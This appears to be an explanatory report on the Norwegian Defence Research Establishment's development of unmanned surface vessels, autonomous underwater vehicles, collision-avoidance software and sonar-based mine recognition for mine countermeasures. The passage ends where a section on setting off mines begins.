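# Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) work on unmanned surface vessels and naval autonomy

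## Why does Norway want drones to clear sea mines, and what is FFI's part?

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (Forsvarets forskningsinstitutt, FFI) is the research institute of Norway's defence sector. Among other things, it works on unmanned surface vessels (USVs), boats that sail without a crew, either by remote control or on their own. FFI uses two USVs, Odin and Frigg, as test boats. Their main purpose is mine countermeasures, which means finding, avoiding, sweeping and destroying sea mines. Norway has traditionally done this with crewed ships that sail into the minefield. It now intends to keep the crew outside and send in drones, on the surface and under water.

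### FFI and the triangle model

The plan for a defence research institute came from a technical committee that the Norwegian high command set up in London during the Second World War. The committee sent its proposal to the Ministry of Defence in the autumn of 1945, and the decision to found FFI followed on 11 April 1946, according to FFI's *Fra Forsvarets forskningsinstitutts historie* (2003). *Status og utvikling innen autonomi for sjøsystemer* (Pettersen, 2019), a talk by FFI's research director for autonomous systems, gives the number of employees as 702.

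FFI answers directly to the Ministry of Defence (Forsvarsdepartementet) but has its own board, and is funded partly by the defence budget and partly by selling research. Forsvarsdepartementet's *Hovedinstruks for Forsvaret forskningsinstitutt* (2026), the standing instruction in force since January 2026, sets out FFI's purpose, which is to do research, development and innovation that strengthen Norway's defence, and to give independent expert advice. Under the instruction, the Armed Forces, including the Navy, plan what they need, and the Norwegian Defence Materiel Agency buys the equipment. FFI supplies research and technology but does not decide what the Navy buys.

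Industry does the manufacturing. In what Norwegians call *trekantsamarbeidet*, the triangle cooperation, FFI, the Armed Forces and a company develop a system together into a finished product. *R&D support to Royal Norwegian Navy programs* (Andersen, 2023) gives as examples the Penguin anti-ship missile, the tiny Black Hornet helicopter drone and the underwater robot HUGIN. In mine countermeasures, the industrial partner is the Kongsberg group. Nils Størkersen, who led the HUGIN project at FFI, told Kongsberg's communications manager, Ove Ronny Haraldsen, that FFI cannot register any value creation until Kongsberg has supplied the product and the Armed Forces have put it into operation. The Ministry of Defence still holds FFI to a similar standard. In the yearly letter that sets FFI's budget and goals, *Tildelingsbrev Forsvarets forskningsinstitutt 2026* (Forsvarsdepartementet, 2025), the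 Ministry asks for a count of deliveries and activities in the triangle and an assessment of their effect.

The model is awkward because FFI must give the Ministry independent advice about technology that FFI developed and its partner sells. Much of the public evidence on the boats also comes from FFI or Kongsberg, so for each result it matters whether someone outside the three-way partnership took the measurements.

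### Mines in the fjords

Many modern sea mines lie on the seabed and explode when they detect the magnetic or electric field or the noise of a passing ship. Haraldsen wrote in 2013 that mines in fjords, coastal waters and harbours would dramatically reduce the Norwegian Navy's freedom of action in a war. Allied help arriving by sea would have to pass through the same waters.

Mines also remain in place long after they are laid. British aircraft mined the approaches to Oslo in 1940 and 1941 and again in 1944 and 1945. The Norwegian Navy cleared these fields in the mid-1990s, but *Exploiting performance measures from advanced SAS systems for autonomous MCM operations* (Sæbø, 2019) puts "cleared" in quotation marks because later searches found more than 30 new objects, and then several more in 2018. Some of these objects may not be mines. Still, the Oslofjord has been searched over decades of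 peacetime, whereas a navy at war would have only days or weeks to clear mines.

Navies deal with mines in several ways. In minehunting, they look for mines one by one, usually with sonar. An operator or a computer picks out an echo and judges whether it looks like a mine. The object is then identified, often with a camera, and destroyed. In influence sweeping, navies tow magnetic, electric or acoustic sources that set off mines by imitating a ship. Clearance divers handle mines by hand and can work in the surf and in very shallow water, where ships cannot go. Fardal and Nakjem (2020), both of FFI, treat all three methods as necessary in *Lightweight influence mine sweeping system for the future Norwegian unmanned MMCM concept*.

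FFI insists on sweeping because of the Norwegian seabed. It reports that extensive mapping shows more than 50% of the Norwegian areas relevant for mine clearance are unsuitable for minehunting. Hunting relies on sonar to tell a mine from its surroundings, and boulders or soft mud can hide one completely. A sweep triggers the mine by imitating a ship, so it can clear a buried mine without finding it if the imitation is good enough. A navy that could only hunt would have to leave those waters closed or accept the risk of sailing through them. The percentage is FFI's own and covers the places where Norway would expect to clear mines, not the whole coast. The general point also applies outside Norway. Janes (2021), reporting on a British order for unmanned sweeps, describes sweeping as the method for difficult waters where hunting is impossible.

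For several decades, many people saw minehunting rather than minesweeping as the answer to sea mines, Alexander Sørensen of the Norwegian firm H. Henriksen told Scott in *Minesweeping comes back to the future*. The interview followed a seminar on minesweeping that the firm hosted with FFI and the Finnish company Patria in Horten in April 2026. Sørensen sees a "growing reawakening" in the field, though his firm makes marine handling systems and has a commercial interest in a revival.

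### The ships that the drones are to replace

In 2020 the Navy had two Oksøy-class minehunters and two Alta-class minesweepers, as well as its divers. The Oksøy ships hunt mines with a hull-mounted sonar and dispose of them with a remotely operated vehicle. The Alta ships have the same sonar and their own disposal weapon, so they can hunt as well as sweep. For sweeping, they tow a magnetic cable and an acoustic source, and they can also cut the moorings of anchored mines, which is called mechanical sweeping.

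The yard delivered the Alta-class ships between 1994 and 1997, and they were meant to last 25 years, until between 2019 and 2022. Fardal and Nakjem expected maintenance costs to rise significantly as the ships approached and passed that age. Replacing them with similar ships would also have been expensive, because a ship that can enter a minefield has to be specially built for it. The idea of doing without such ships was not new. In 2011, Norway joined with France, Italy and Poland in a European Defence Agency project called *Modular Lightweight Minesweeping*. Because dedicated minesweepers tend to need large crews and a lot of maintenance, the project aimed to demonstrate sweep gear light enough for small USVs.

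### How HUGIN won the Navy over

HUGIN gave the Navy confidence in drones. It is an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), an untethered robot that carries out its mission without continuous remote control. The project began in the late 1970s, when Per Thoresen, a research director at FFI, proposed driving small submarines with batteries that take their oxygen from seawater. Around 1990 FFI's researchers had a version that looked strong enough, with magnesium as the fuel and electrodes shaped like bottle brushes to take up the oxygen. At four knots the battery needed about 20 litres of seawater flowing through it every second, according to *HUGIN*, FFI's 2005 history. Størkersen explains in FFI's *The story of Hugin* that a cable would have slowed the vehicle too much for this to work, so it had to operate without one.

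In May 1993 the first vehicle, AUV Demo, covered 109 nautical miles in the Skagerrak. It had a couple of mishaps but finished with about 90% of its energy left. The intelligence staff had paid for it, but the Armed Forces as a whole remained unenthusiastic. They had cable-controlled vehicles in mind for minehunting, and would mostly work at depths of less than 400 metres, where they saw no advantage in doing without a cable.

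The oil company Statoil needed detailed maps of the seabed because it was heading into waters more than 1,000 metres deep off mid-Norway. A 1994 study found that untethered vehicles were competitive in waters deeper than 600 metres. In 1995 Statoil, FFI and the manufacturer Simrad, which later became Kongsberg Maritime, started the HUGIN project with civilian money.

A trial in the Boknafjord in June 1997 then weakened the military objection. HUGIN competed with Solo, an established cable-controlled vehicle with a well-trained team, to survey the bottom at 300 to 350 metres, depths at which the Armed Forces had seen no advantage in going without a cable. The survey company Stolt Comex Seaways analysed the results as a neutral party and found HUGIN three to four times as efficient. Although this account comes from FFI, the outside analysis makes the result one of the firmer ones in HUGIN's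 early history.

FFI persuaded the Navy itself with a demonstration aboard the minehunter KNM Karmøy on 6 December 2001. FFI's team had fitted the ship out in a few days with a borrowed launching ramp and a mast from a naval store. HUGIN first searched an area while sending data back to the ship. It then went on alone, out of contact, to a place where the team had laid four dummy mines, and searched it from just above the seabed. Once HUGIN was back on deck, software found the dummies in the data. The demonstration was a poor measure of HUGIN's performance because the team had chosen the site and laid the targets. But naval officers saw the method work from one of their own ships, and Størkersen later told Haraldsen that this was the breakthrough in getting the concept accepted. A few months afterwards, the Navy decided to refit the Karmøy properly for HUGIN.

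The Navy received a prototype in 2004 and a more complete one in 2008. According to Pettersen's timeline, HUGIN was part of the Oksøy class's operational equipment from 2010 and deployed with a NATO force. In 2017 the Materiel Agency ordered four more. Kongsberg Maritime's *The Norwegian armed forces procures HUGIN autonomous underwater vehicles* gives the price as NOK 155 million and the depth rating as 3,000 metres. The order included launching gear for the minehunters and gear in mobile containers. Two of the four systems were to operate from containers on any available ship, so Norway could do some of its minehunting without a dedicated minehunter.

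### The 2015 order and the concept

In 2015 the Ministry ordered a study of how to replace the whole mine countermeasures force, and told the planners to concentrate on unmanned systems that would get the "man out of the minefield" when possible. The Chief of the Navy said the same year that the future capability should build on an unmanned concept. Fardal and Nakjem attribute the Ministry's instruction directly to the operational testing of HUGIN, which had given the Navy "great confidence" in unmanned systems.

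HUGIN's years of good service under water were a sound reason to look into USVs, but they could not show that a boat would manage on the surface. HUGIN works near the seabed, where it meets almost no traffic, while a USV has to avoid ferries, fishing boats and skerries in a narrow fjord.

Safety was the main motive but not the only one. In the 2018 article *Fremtidens autonome ubemannede kapasiteter i Sjøforsvaret*, Hareide, Relling and colleagues from the Naval Academy, FFI and the technical university NTNU add that people tire, lose concentration and need food, which limits what a crewed vessel can do. They think the unmanned solution will probably also be cheaper. Another aim is to need fewer people, but they say autonomy cannot guarantee this, because someone still has to operate, maintain and supply the drones around the clock.

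The study ended by recommending unmanned systems that work from a crewed ship outside the mined area. As Fardal and Nakjem and FFI describe it, the concept has these parts, though not necessarily in this order:

1. A crewed ship brings the drones to the area and stops outside the minefield. Other military transport can also carry the USVs, by air, sea or road, and the operators can then work from a mobile station on land.
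2. AUVs search the seabed, find the mines and identify them.
3. A USV takes a single-use disposal weapon into the area. An optical cable links the weapon to the boat, and an operator on the ship steers it to the mine and fires it.
4. USVs tow sweep gear through the area in a set pattern, and return to the ship when they have finished or need fuel.
5. Clearance divers take over in complicated cases.

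Besides towing equipment and carrying weapons, the USV can transport an AUV to its search area and relay messages between the AUV and the operator. When the USV sweeps for mines, it tows the sources well behind it, partly so that an exploding mine does not damage the boat.

In FFI's 2020 concept, the crew most likely launches the sweep from the ship and attaches it to the USV before the USV leaves. The USV then needs no machinery for launching and recovering the sweep, so it can be smaller. Kongsberg's *Maritime Mine Counter Measures*, however, describes USVs that carry the gear into the minefield and launch it there. Either the two partners picture this step differently or the concept has changed since 2020.

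### Odin and Frigg

According to Pettersen, remote control alone would not be enough for such boats, because radio contact may be poor or absent, the Navy must expect to lose GPS, and one operator should be able to look after many vehicles. The boats therefore need to perceive and decide for themselves, and FFI needed something to develop that ability on.

Odin and Frigg are 35-foot (about 11-metre) boats with 600 horsepower and water jets instead of propellers. Odin carries cameras, radar, satellite navigation and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. FFI uses both boats to develop obstacle avoidance, track planning and navigation without GPS, and for all its other USV trials. Odin is intended for surveys and mine countermeasures. The FFI report *An automatic route planning service for unmanned surface vehicles* specifies that it should navigate on its own close to shore, where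 Norway's mine problem is.

The boats work out of Horten, a naval town on the Oslofjord where FFI does much of its maritime research. In August 2017 FFI and Kongsberg showed Odin avoiding obstacles at high speed in the fjord there, as MarineLink's *Autonomous Shipping Test Site Opens in Norway* reported. The controller aboard was Kongsberg's K-Mate, which according to Pettersen builds on FFI's own autonomy framework, so Kongsberg was already turning FFI's research into a product. The boats are no longer used only for mine clearance. Frigg also takes part in SEACURE, a European project on submarine hunting and the protection of seabed infrastructure that began in late 2024 and, according to FFI's *Strengthening seabed security*, runs until 2028.

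## How do FFI's boats find their way and avoid collisions?

Odin and Frigg use separate software to plan a route and to avoid obstacles along it. The route planner uses sea charts to keep the boats clear of land and shallows. Once a boat is under way, the software framework Warpath turns readings from radar, lidar and navigation instruments into situational awareness, which is the vessel's estimate of where it is, where land lies and what other objects are doing. Warpath passes this estimate to the Hybrid Autonomy Layer (HAL), FFI's decision software, which chooses what to do and sends commands to the boat's control system. *Autonomous Systems for Defence Applications* (Smestad, 2018) already showed the same chain. Most of what is public about Warpath comes from its developers. *Warpath ASV* (Larsen, Smestad and Haavardsholm, 2024) describes the framework as of October 2024.

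### Planning the route

Before anyone requests a route, the planner converts electronic navigation charts, in the international S-57 format, into a graph, which is a network of points joined by lines that the boat can sail along. For each request, it searches the graph for the best chain of lines from start to destination. This route is coarse, so a final step refines it into a path that a USV can follow directly. FFI used the planner in live tests with Odin and found its routes suitable for waters close to shore, according to *An automatic route planning service for unmanned surface vehicles*.

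FFI's *Den autonome framtid* (2019), a popular introduction to the institute's work on autonomy, describes a planner called Magellan, apparently the same service or a later version of it. Magellan also uses terrain maps and weather forecasts. The best route depends on the mission, because staying hidden may matter more than arriving early. In one example, the planned route takes Odin around Vealøs at Horten, at a safe distance from land and shallows.

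Charts do not show vessels such as ferries or rubber dinghies, though, and a boat that has lost its position can make little use of a charted route. Warpath has to help with both problems.

### Radar far out, lidar close in

The main sensor is a Simrad HALO-3, a consumer navigation radar. Near Horten, FFI sets its range to about one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres), which lets it detect objects from about 40 metres outwards. Radar works at night and in bad weather. The HALO-3's beam is 2.4 degrees wide, or nearly 80 metres at one nautical mile, so two boats close together at that distance can look like one.

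Lidar is far more precise, measuring distances to within a few centimetres, and it scans all the way around the boat 10 or 20 times a second. Water absorbs or deflects most of the laser light, so nearly everything the lidar detects is a possible obstacle. The exceptions are whitecaps and the boat's own wake, which the software has to handle separately.

Lidar's weakness is its short range. The longer-ranged of FFI's two models has a nominal range of 240 metres, but Larsen and colleagues report that the chance of detecting an object drops drastically beyond 50 metres, by an amount that depends on the object. They think lidar should ideally reach at least 200 metres, to leave enough time to react. Two boats approaching each other at a combined 40 knots cover 200 metres in about ten seconds and 50 metres in about two and a half. Radar therefore has to detect most traffic, small obstacles and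 sea marks, while lidar covers the area next to the boat.

In one recorded case, another vessel came close to Odin and then moved away. The radar detected it at first, the lidar did so inside the radar's minimum range, and the radar picked it up again as it left. Warpath tracked it as a single object throughout.

Both sensors depend on the inertial navigation system, which measures the boat's rotation and acceleration and combines them with satellite positions and speed-log readings. A radar echo or laser return gives a direction relative to the boat, so the software needs to know which way the boat was pointing at that instant. If the boat is turning at 10 degrees a second and the sensor's clock is off by a tenth of a second, an object 500 metres away will appear almost 9 metres out of place.

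This is why FFI's advice on buying sensors is mostly about clocks and interfaces. In 2018 FFI tried a FLIR M400 camera, which had good zoom, a thermal sensor and mechanical stabilisation. FFI gave it up because its interface was meant for manual operation and allowed neither automatic timestamps nor precise control. Its replacement, an Axis Q6318, has no thermal sensor or mechanical stabilisation, but its clock can be synchronised with the rest of the boat. Larsen and colleagues say that such problems do not appear in data sheets, so engineers find them only by trying the equipment. The radar has a similar drawback, since it delivers only images its own electronics have already processed. Larsen and colleagues also advise paying for robust hardware, because shock and vibration can cause faults that look like software errors.

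### A map of land and water

Warpath divides the area around the boat into a grid. For each cell it stores one number, the logarithm of the odds of land against water:

L = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is the probability that the cell contains land, meaning anything that is not water. A log-odds value of zero means even odds, a large positive value means almost certainly land, and a large negative value almost certainly water. This form lets Warpath combine readings from different sensors and moments by adding them.

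In an invented example, a cell starts at even odds of being land. Two readings each give an 80% probability of land, and a third gives 30%.

| Reading | Added to L | New L | Probability of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 | 50% |
| 80% land | +1.39 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 80% land | +1.39 | 2.77 | about 94% |
| 30% land | −0.85 | 1.93 | about 87% |

The simple sum is correct only if the cell stays the same and the errors in the readings are independent. If the same breaking wave caused both of the 80% readings, the second added no new evidence, and 94% is too high. A lidar that scans many times a second could easily repeat such an error. Warpath partly corrects for this by moving every cell's value slowly back towards zero, so that old evidence fades. Larsen and colleagues found the lidar map "surprisingly robust" to foaming waves, which produce false detections that come and go. A false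 echo that stayed in the same place would be harder to remove.

Warpath weights each reading by how the sensor obtained it. The higher a laser return lies above the water, the more strongly it counts as evidence of an obstacle. A ray that passes over a cell without hitting anything counts as evidence of water, and counts more the lower it passes. With radar, Warpath treats everything up to the first echo as water and the echo itself as land or structure. It ignores whatever lies behind the echo, so the far side of an island stays unknown until the boat has sailed round it.

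Sea charts also go into the map, but with values close to zero, so sensor readings soon override them. This is sensible for a new pier or a moored barge, but helps less with a rock just under the surface, which neither radar nor lidar can detect. Larsen and colleagues do not list an echo sounder among the sensors, so the boat depends on its charts and an accurate position to avoid such a rock.

### Tracking objects relative to the boat

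Warpath treats small, separate echoes as objects. It gives each one an identity, classifies it as moving or stationary and estimates its motion, so HAL can compare where the object is heading with where the boat is going. Warpath stores all these positions relative to the boat instead of as points on a chart.

The reason is that satellite positions can jump or disappear. Say that a buoy lies 100 metres ahead and the boat's satellite position suddenly shifts by 20 metres. If the software plots radar echoes on a chart, the buoy's next echo would land 20 metres from the previous one, and the software might conclude that the buoy had moved or that there were two buoys. If it measures positions from the boat instead, the buoy would still be 100 metres ahead.

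Using positions relative to the boat requires more calculation, because they all change whenever the boat moves or turns. To update them, Warpath needs only the boat's movement since the last measurement, which an inertial system measures well over short periods. Larsen and colleagues recommend relative positions even for boats with expensive navigation equipment, because in most cases they are also more precise when satellite navigation works.

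The boats also receive AIS, the position reports that ships broadcast by radio, but FFI has switched it off in Warpath. The reports lack proper timestamps, and the timing can be uncertain by as much as 30 seconds. A ship at 10 knots covers about 150 metres in that time. The reports also don't include the accuracy of the ship's own navigation, and anyone can send false ones. In 2019, FFI fed AIS into the tracker like any other sensor and found that tracking could be worse than with the boat's own sensors alone.

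FFI would still like to use AIS to learn a ship's identity and type. It proposes keeping AIS tracks mostly separate and combining them gradually with those from the sensors, with safeguards so that a false report cannot corrupt the result. This seems the right approach for a military boat, which cannot count on other ships to report their positions truthfully.

### Finding the position without satellites

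Relative tracking lets a boat avoid what its sensors detect when GNSS, satellite navigation such as GPS, is jammed or missing. It does not tell the boat where it is on the chart. The inertial system can carry the last known position forward, but small errors accumulate. FFI therefore developed a method that corrects the position by comparing the radar image with the coastline:

1. The software turns one sweep of the radar into a small map of the visible coastline.
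2. It shifts this map over a stored chart until the two fit as well as possible, which gives the boat's position and an estimate of the uncertainty.
3. It gives the result two scores. Confidence depends on how much the surrounding landscape offers to match, and quality on how well the radar image agrees with the chart.
4. It sends the result to the navigation system.

The method needs an irregular coastline. Beside a long, straight shore, the radar image fits equally well at many points, so the boat's position along the shore stays uncertain. Two similar stretches of coast are more dangerous, because the software may match the image to the wrong one and still give the match high scores for confidence and quality.

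If the radar detects no land, the software marks the result as invalid. But if the coast is just out of range and another vessel appears near the edge of the radar image, in the direction of land, the software can mistake the vessel for the coast and shift the boat's estimated position to fit. It then treats the result as valid, but gives it a low score.

Larsen and colleagues report that experiments show the method can "greatly improve" positioning without GNSS. They give no error in metres, and the 2021 FFI report they cite on the navigation system is restricted, so an outsider cannot judge whether the position is accurate enough for a boat to pass close to an underwater rock.

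### How HAL decides

HAL receives a task, plans how to carry it out and requests suitable routes from the route planner. It breaks the task into a sequence of smaller ones only when the work is about to start, so that the sequence fits the situation at that moment. If the situation changes enough to affect the sequence, HAL plans again. Other processes run continuously alongside the planning, receiving messages from the other modules and sending commands to the vessel's controls. FFI compares the problem to controlling computer game characters that have no human player and must handle many different tasks.

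HAL also runs on HUGIN, the driverless car Olav and small drones. FFI designed it for different degrees of human control, so an operator can leave a simple task to the boat and help with a harder one.

FFI appears not to have published the algorithm HAL uses to calculate a new course and speed when another boat is in the way, including how early HAL acts and how much room it leaves. In 2019, FFI wrote that developers seldom use deep learning to control vehicles, because it is hard to validate a system whose own decisions change its surroundings. HAL's collision avoidance therefore probably does not rely on deep learning, but this is an inference.

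One publicly documented method tested on the boats, the "constant avoidance angle" method, steers a vessel past an obstacle at a fixed angle to the obstacle's edge. *Collision Avoidance for Underactuated Marine Vehicles Using the Constant Avoidance Angle Algorithm* (Syre Wiig, Pettersen and Krogstad) derives conditions under which the method guarantees safe avoidance when obstacles are sparse, and reports a test on the research ship *Gunnerus*. Hansen (2023), in a master's thesis at NTNU, later adapted the method for Odin and Frigg towing a minesweep in formation, and tested it in simulation and on the boats. This trial is not evidence that HAL normally uses the method.

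Kongsberg's commercial controller, K-Mate, connects to a vessel's propulsion and steering, either through the autopilot or through the system that holds the vessel in position. It follows a planned route, uses data from distance sensors to avoid collisions and lets an operator take over. Haraldsen wrote that K-Mate controlled Odin, but FFI wrote two years later that HAL did. Both statements may be true, since K-Mate builds on FFI's autonomy framework, but the boundary between the two systems is unclear.

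### The rules of the road

Avoiding a collision is not enough if the manoeuvre confuses the other skipper. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea, COLREGS, therefore assign duties. For vessels under engine power and in sight of one another, the main ones are:

- When two vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right), so that they pass port side to port side.
- When two vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and should avoid crossing in front.
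- When one vessel overtakes another, the overtaking vessel keeps clear.

These are Rules 14, 15 and 13. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019), a paper on a different avoidance system, adds the general duties that matter most for steering. Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to act early and substantially. Rule 17 requires the other, "stand-on" vessel to keep its course and speed at first. The stand-on vessel may act once it becomes clear that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action, and must act when the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone.

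Rule 8, which *Aeolus Ocean* (2023) quotes, requires a change of course or speed large enough for another vessel to notice by eye or on radar. It warns against a series of small changes, which an automatic controller would tend to make when correcting its course. Rule 17 is probably harder for software because the boat must first keep its course and speed, then judge that the other skipper is failing to act, and then respond before it is too late.

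### The trials off Horten

In the August 2017 demonstration, Odin had nobody aboard. Haraldsen, apparently describing the same event, says that the boat headed for a rubber dinghy docked in the harbour. The radar detected the dinghy first, then the lidar. Odin turned sharply to starboard, passed the dinghy in a wide arc and returned to its course. Larsen and colleagues confirm that Odin avoided an object that Warpath had tracked with both sensors. The trial tested the whole chain from sensor to manoeuvre, but the turn to starboard is not evidence that Odin could follow COLREGS, because a docked dinghy does not move and has no duties under those rules.

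FFI tested one of the COLREGS rules in June 2018. Odin detected that it was meeting a small boat, *Småen*, head-on and manoeuvred on its own, complying with COLREGS according to Larsen and colleagues. They report that it also successfully avoided *Småen* in a demonstration for the Minister of Transport in August.

These results come from real tests with a moving boat, but the public evidence for them is largely photographs and captions. Larsen and colleagues do not say how many times FFI ran each test, how fast the boats were going, how close they came or whether any attempts failed. The equipment has also changed since April 2018, when Smestad presented an older Simrad radar and a lidar with 32 lasers. The current lidar models have 64 and 128 lasers.

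FFI's claims about collision avoidance have become narrower. In 2019 it wrote that Odin could follow the traffic rules at sea. That same year, *Autonomi innen fremtidig MCM* (Hauge and Fardal, 2019), a joint presentation by the Navy and FFI, still listed COLREGS as a research topic, along with HAL and positioning without GPS. In 2023 Andersen described the work as collision avoidance in accordance with "selected COLREGS", without naming the rules. They presumably cover head-on meetings, given the 2018 trial. Hansen's thesis also refers to "selected" scenarios, but it concerns boats in formation and does not specify which rules HAL follows.

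The 2017 and 2018 trials did not test crossing, overtaking, or encounters with several vessels at once or with a skipper who breaks the rules. The boats may have difficulty when another vessel overtakes them, because their radar has a blind sector of about 64 degrees astern. Under COLREGS, a vessel counts as overtaking if it approaches within a 135-degree sector astern, so the radar misses nearly half of that sector. The lidar covers all directions, but is reliable only at short range.

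Which boat must give way also depends on the types of vessel involved. A boat under engine power must normally keep out of the way of sailing boats and vessels engaged in fishing, whichever side they come from. Warpath can detect objects and track their movement with radar and lidar, but this is not always enough to tell a sailing boat from a motorboat. Cameras could help, and off-the-shelf image-recognition software found boats surprisingly well in FFI's 2018 tests. But when Larsen and colleagues described Warpath in 2024, it was using neither cameras nor AIS, and FFI was working to bring a camera back.

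## How do the drones hunt and sweep mines?

HUGIN hunts for mines, and Odin and Frigg sweep them. FFI has published measurements of how well its software recognizes mine-like shapes in HUGIN's sonar images, but the public evidence on its two-boat sweeping is mostly short descriptions and photographs.

### Making a sharp sonar image

A sonar sends out a pulse of sound, called a ping, and records the echoes with a row of underwater microphones, called an array. The longer the array, the finer the detail. Roy Edgar Hansen, in *Introduction to Synthetic Aperture Sonar*, gives the smallest angle at which a sonar can tell two objects apart as

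β = λ / L

where λ is the wavelength of the sound and L is the length of the array. HUGIN's HISAS 1030 sonar has a 1.2-metre array and works at about 100 kilohertz, which means a wavelength of about 1.5 centimetres. With a single ping, it could separate two objects 100 metres away only if they were about 1.25 metres apart. At 200 metres they would have to be 2.5 metres apart, so many mines would be little more than a dot. A higher frequency would give more detail, but seawater absorbs high frequencies faster, so the sonar would not reach as far.

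Synthetic aperture sonar lengthens the array by moving it. HUGIN pings repeatedly along a nearly straight track, and the software combines the echoes as if one very long array had recorded them. Because the transmitter moves as well as the receiver, the finest detail along the track at range R becomes

δ = Rλ / 2L

where L is now the distance HUGIN travels while collecting the echoes. To show details of 4 centimetres at 100 metres, it has to combine echoes from about 19 metres of track, and at 200 metres from about 38. The software uses more pings for the more distant parts of the seabed, so the detail stays the same across the image. Kongsberg Maritime's *First field results for the HISAS synthetic aperture sonar* describes an early image, of a wreck off Horten, with a resolution of about 4 centimetres and 40 pings behind each beam. The gain matters most for small objects. Hansen, Groen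 and Callow, in *Image enhancement in synthetic aperture sonar*, estimate that a conventional side-scan sonar gives about two independent pixels along a typical mine at 100 metres, whereas a good synthetic aperture sonar gives more than 15.

The method limits how fast HUGIN can search. Between pings it can move at most 60 centimetres, half the length of its real array, without leaving gaps. At 2 metres a second that takes 0.3 seconds, enough time for sound to travel about 225 metres out and the same distance back. Doubling HUGIN's speed would halve the sonar's range.

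The software also needs the array's position at each ping to within a fraction of a wavelength, here a few millimetres. Even HUGIN's advanced inertial navigation is generally not that accurate, according to Hansen's *Robust synthetic aperture sonar for autonomous underwater vehicles*. HUGIN therefore pings often enough for some of the array's positions to overlap from one ping to the next. The software compares the echoes from the overlapping positions to calculate how the vehicle moved between pings. More overlap makes the result more reliable but reduces the area of seabed HUGIN covers in an hour.

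### Judging the image and changing the track

Sharp sonar images are hardest to get in the kind of water where Norway expects to clear mines. Steep terrain forces HUGIN off a straight track, currents push it sideways, and layers of water with different sound speeds blur the image. In shallow water, sound also bounces off the surface and produces false echoes. If the sonar's useful range shrinks from 200 metres to 100 and HUGIN keeps to its planned tracks, it will leave unsearched strips between them.

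FFI's software checks for this by measuring coherence, which is how closely the signals from two receivers match, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under certain assumptions, coherence γ can be converted into a ratio of signal to noise:

signal / noise = γ / (1 − γ)

At a coherence of 0.9, the signal is nine times as strong as the noise, and at 0.5 they are equal. In one shallow-water survey, Hansen found places with strong echoes but low coherence, a sign that sound was arriving via the surface. This was hard to see from the sonar image alone. The useful range also varied a lot along a single track, so no fixed track spacing would have suited all of it.

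A mine can be hard to pick out in a boulder field even when the sonar image is sharp, so FFI measures the image's complexity as well as its coherence. Complexity is based on the variation in brightness at several scales and how strongly the pattern runs in one direction. The program MCM Insite looks up coherence and complexity in a table that FFI built from sonar images for which the right answers were known, then maps how likely HUGIN was to find a mine in each part of the area. The map is an estimate and could be wrong on a type of seabed that the table does not cover well.

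Sæbø reports that FFI has demonstrated HUGIN using these measures during a mission. The vehicle sets the distance between tracks according to coherence. If the estimated performance is too low at the end of the search, HUGIN sails another set of tracks at right angles to the first. This probably helps because an object that is hard to recognize from one side may be easier from another.

In October 2013, HUGIN carried out a whole mine hunt in one trip during MANEX'13, an international trial off Elba. It searched the area, processed the sonar images on board, picked out possible mines and planned a route back to photograph them. It returned with sonar images and photographs of the objects, including a dummy mine. Before this, an AUV typically followed a fixed plan, and people looked at the images afterwards. The trial showed that the steps could work together without an operator, but Sæbø does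 not say how many dummies there were or how many HUGIN missed.

### Recognizing possible mines

In FFI's recognition software, a detector first marks every spot in the sonar image that might be an object. A neural network then sorts these spots into cylinders, truncated cones, wedges and clutter, which covers everything else. The three shapes resemble those of many seabed mines. FFI knew where the objects with these shapes lay on the seabed, so it could check the network's classifications.

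In 2023, Warakagoda and Midtgaard, in *Deep Learning Based SAS Image Classification with Supplementary Information of Imaging Geometry*, tried to improve the sorting by simulating how each shape would look from HUGIN's height and distance. The software compared the real image with the simulated ones as well as classifying it in the usual way. The results with both methods combined were:

| True object | Test images | Correctly recognized | Mistaken for clutter |
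|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | 883 | 460 (52%) | 420 |
| Truncated cone | 652 | 547 (84%) | 105 |
| Wedge | 156 | 17 (11%) | 139 |
| Clutter | 19,433 | 19,308 (99%) | – |

The comparison with simulated images helped only slightly. With it, the software found 16 more cylinders and seven more cones than the network alone, but raised 17 more false alarms. More importantly, the software dismissed nearly half the cylinders and most of the wedges as clutter. The wedge figure is uncertain because the whole collection had only about 200 wedge images. About a tenth of those went into the test, and the researchers then multiplied the test images by flipping and shifting them. The paper reports an average recall (the share of each class that the software recognizes) of 51%, but the counts in its table give about 62%.

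Results were much better the next year, when Warakagoda and Midtgaard (*Vision Transformers for Sonar Image Classification*, 2024) used about 5,000 images of the three shapes instead of about 2,800. They compared several networks, and the one with the highest recall was the same type as in 2023. It classified 98.7% of the test images correctly, with an average recall of 87.3% and an average precision (the share of its labels that were right) of 97.4%. The vision transformer, the newer type of network they had set out to test, did about as well but no better, probably because it needs more training data.

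The 98.7% is the least useful of these figures, as the researchers point out. About 94% of the images showed clutter, so software that labelled every image as clutter would be right about 94% of the time. When the researchers retrained only the last layer of the network, it was right 95.7% of the time but had an average recall of 39%. The 87.3% also includes clutter, which the network almost certainly recognizes nearly every time. The average for the three mine-like shapes alone is probably about 83%, so the software missed roughly one in six.

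Neither study measures a whole minehunt, because the tests begin with spots that the detector has already marked. They do not count objects that the detector missed or that lay buried in mud. However, HUGIN may pass the same object several times, which gives it several chances to recognize it. Kongsberg sells recognition software called SITAR, which it developed with FFI. Kongsberg's *Safer, faster, and more effective mine countermeasures operations* describes SITAR as recognizing specific mine types "with high accuracy" but gives no figures.

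FFI is also working on change detection, a method that can find mines without information about what they look like. In peacetime, a navy records the seabed in ports and along important shipping routes. In a crisis, it surveys them again, and software searches for objects that were not there before. *Automated Change Detection in Streaming SAS Imagery* (Midtgaard, 2018) describes this as an important use of sonar images in minehunting. It should help most where the seabed is full of boulders, since the boulders appear in both surveys. But the navy must have surveyed the right places in advance, and the method would still miss a buried mine.

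### Two ways to set off a mine

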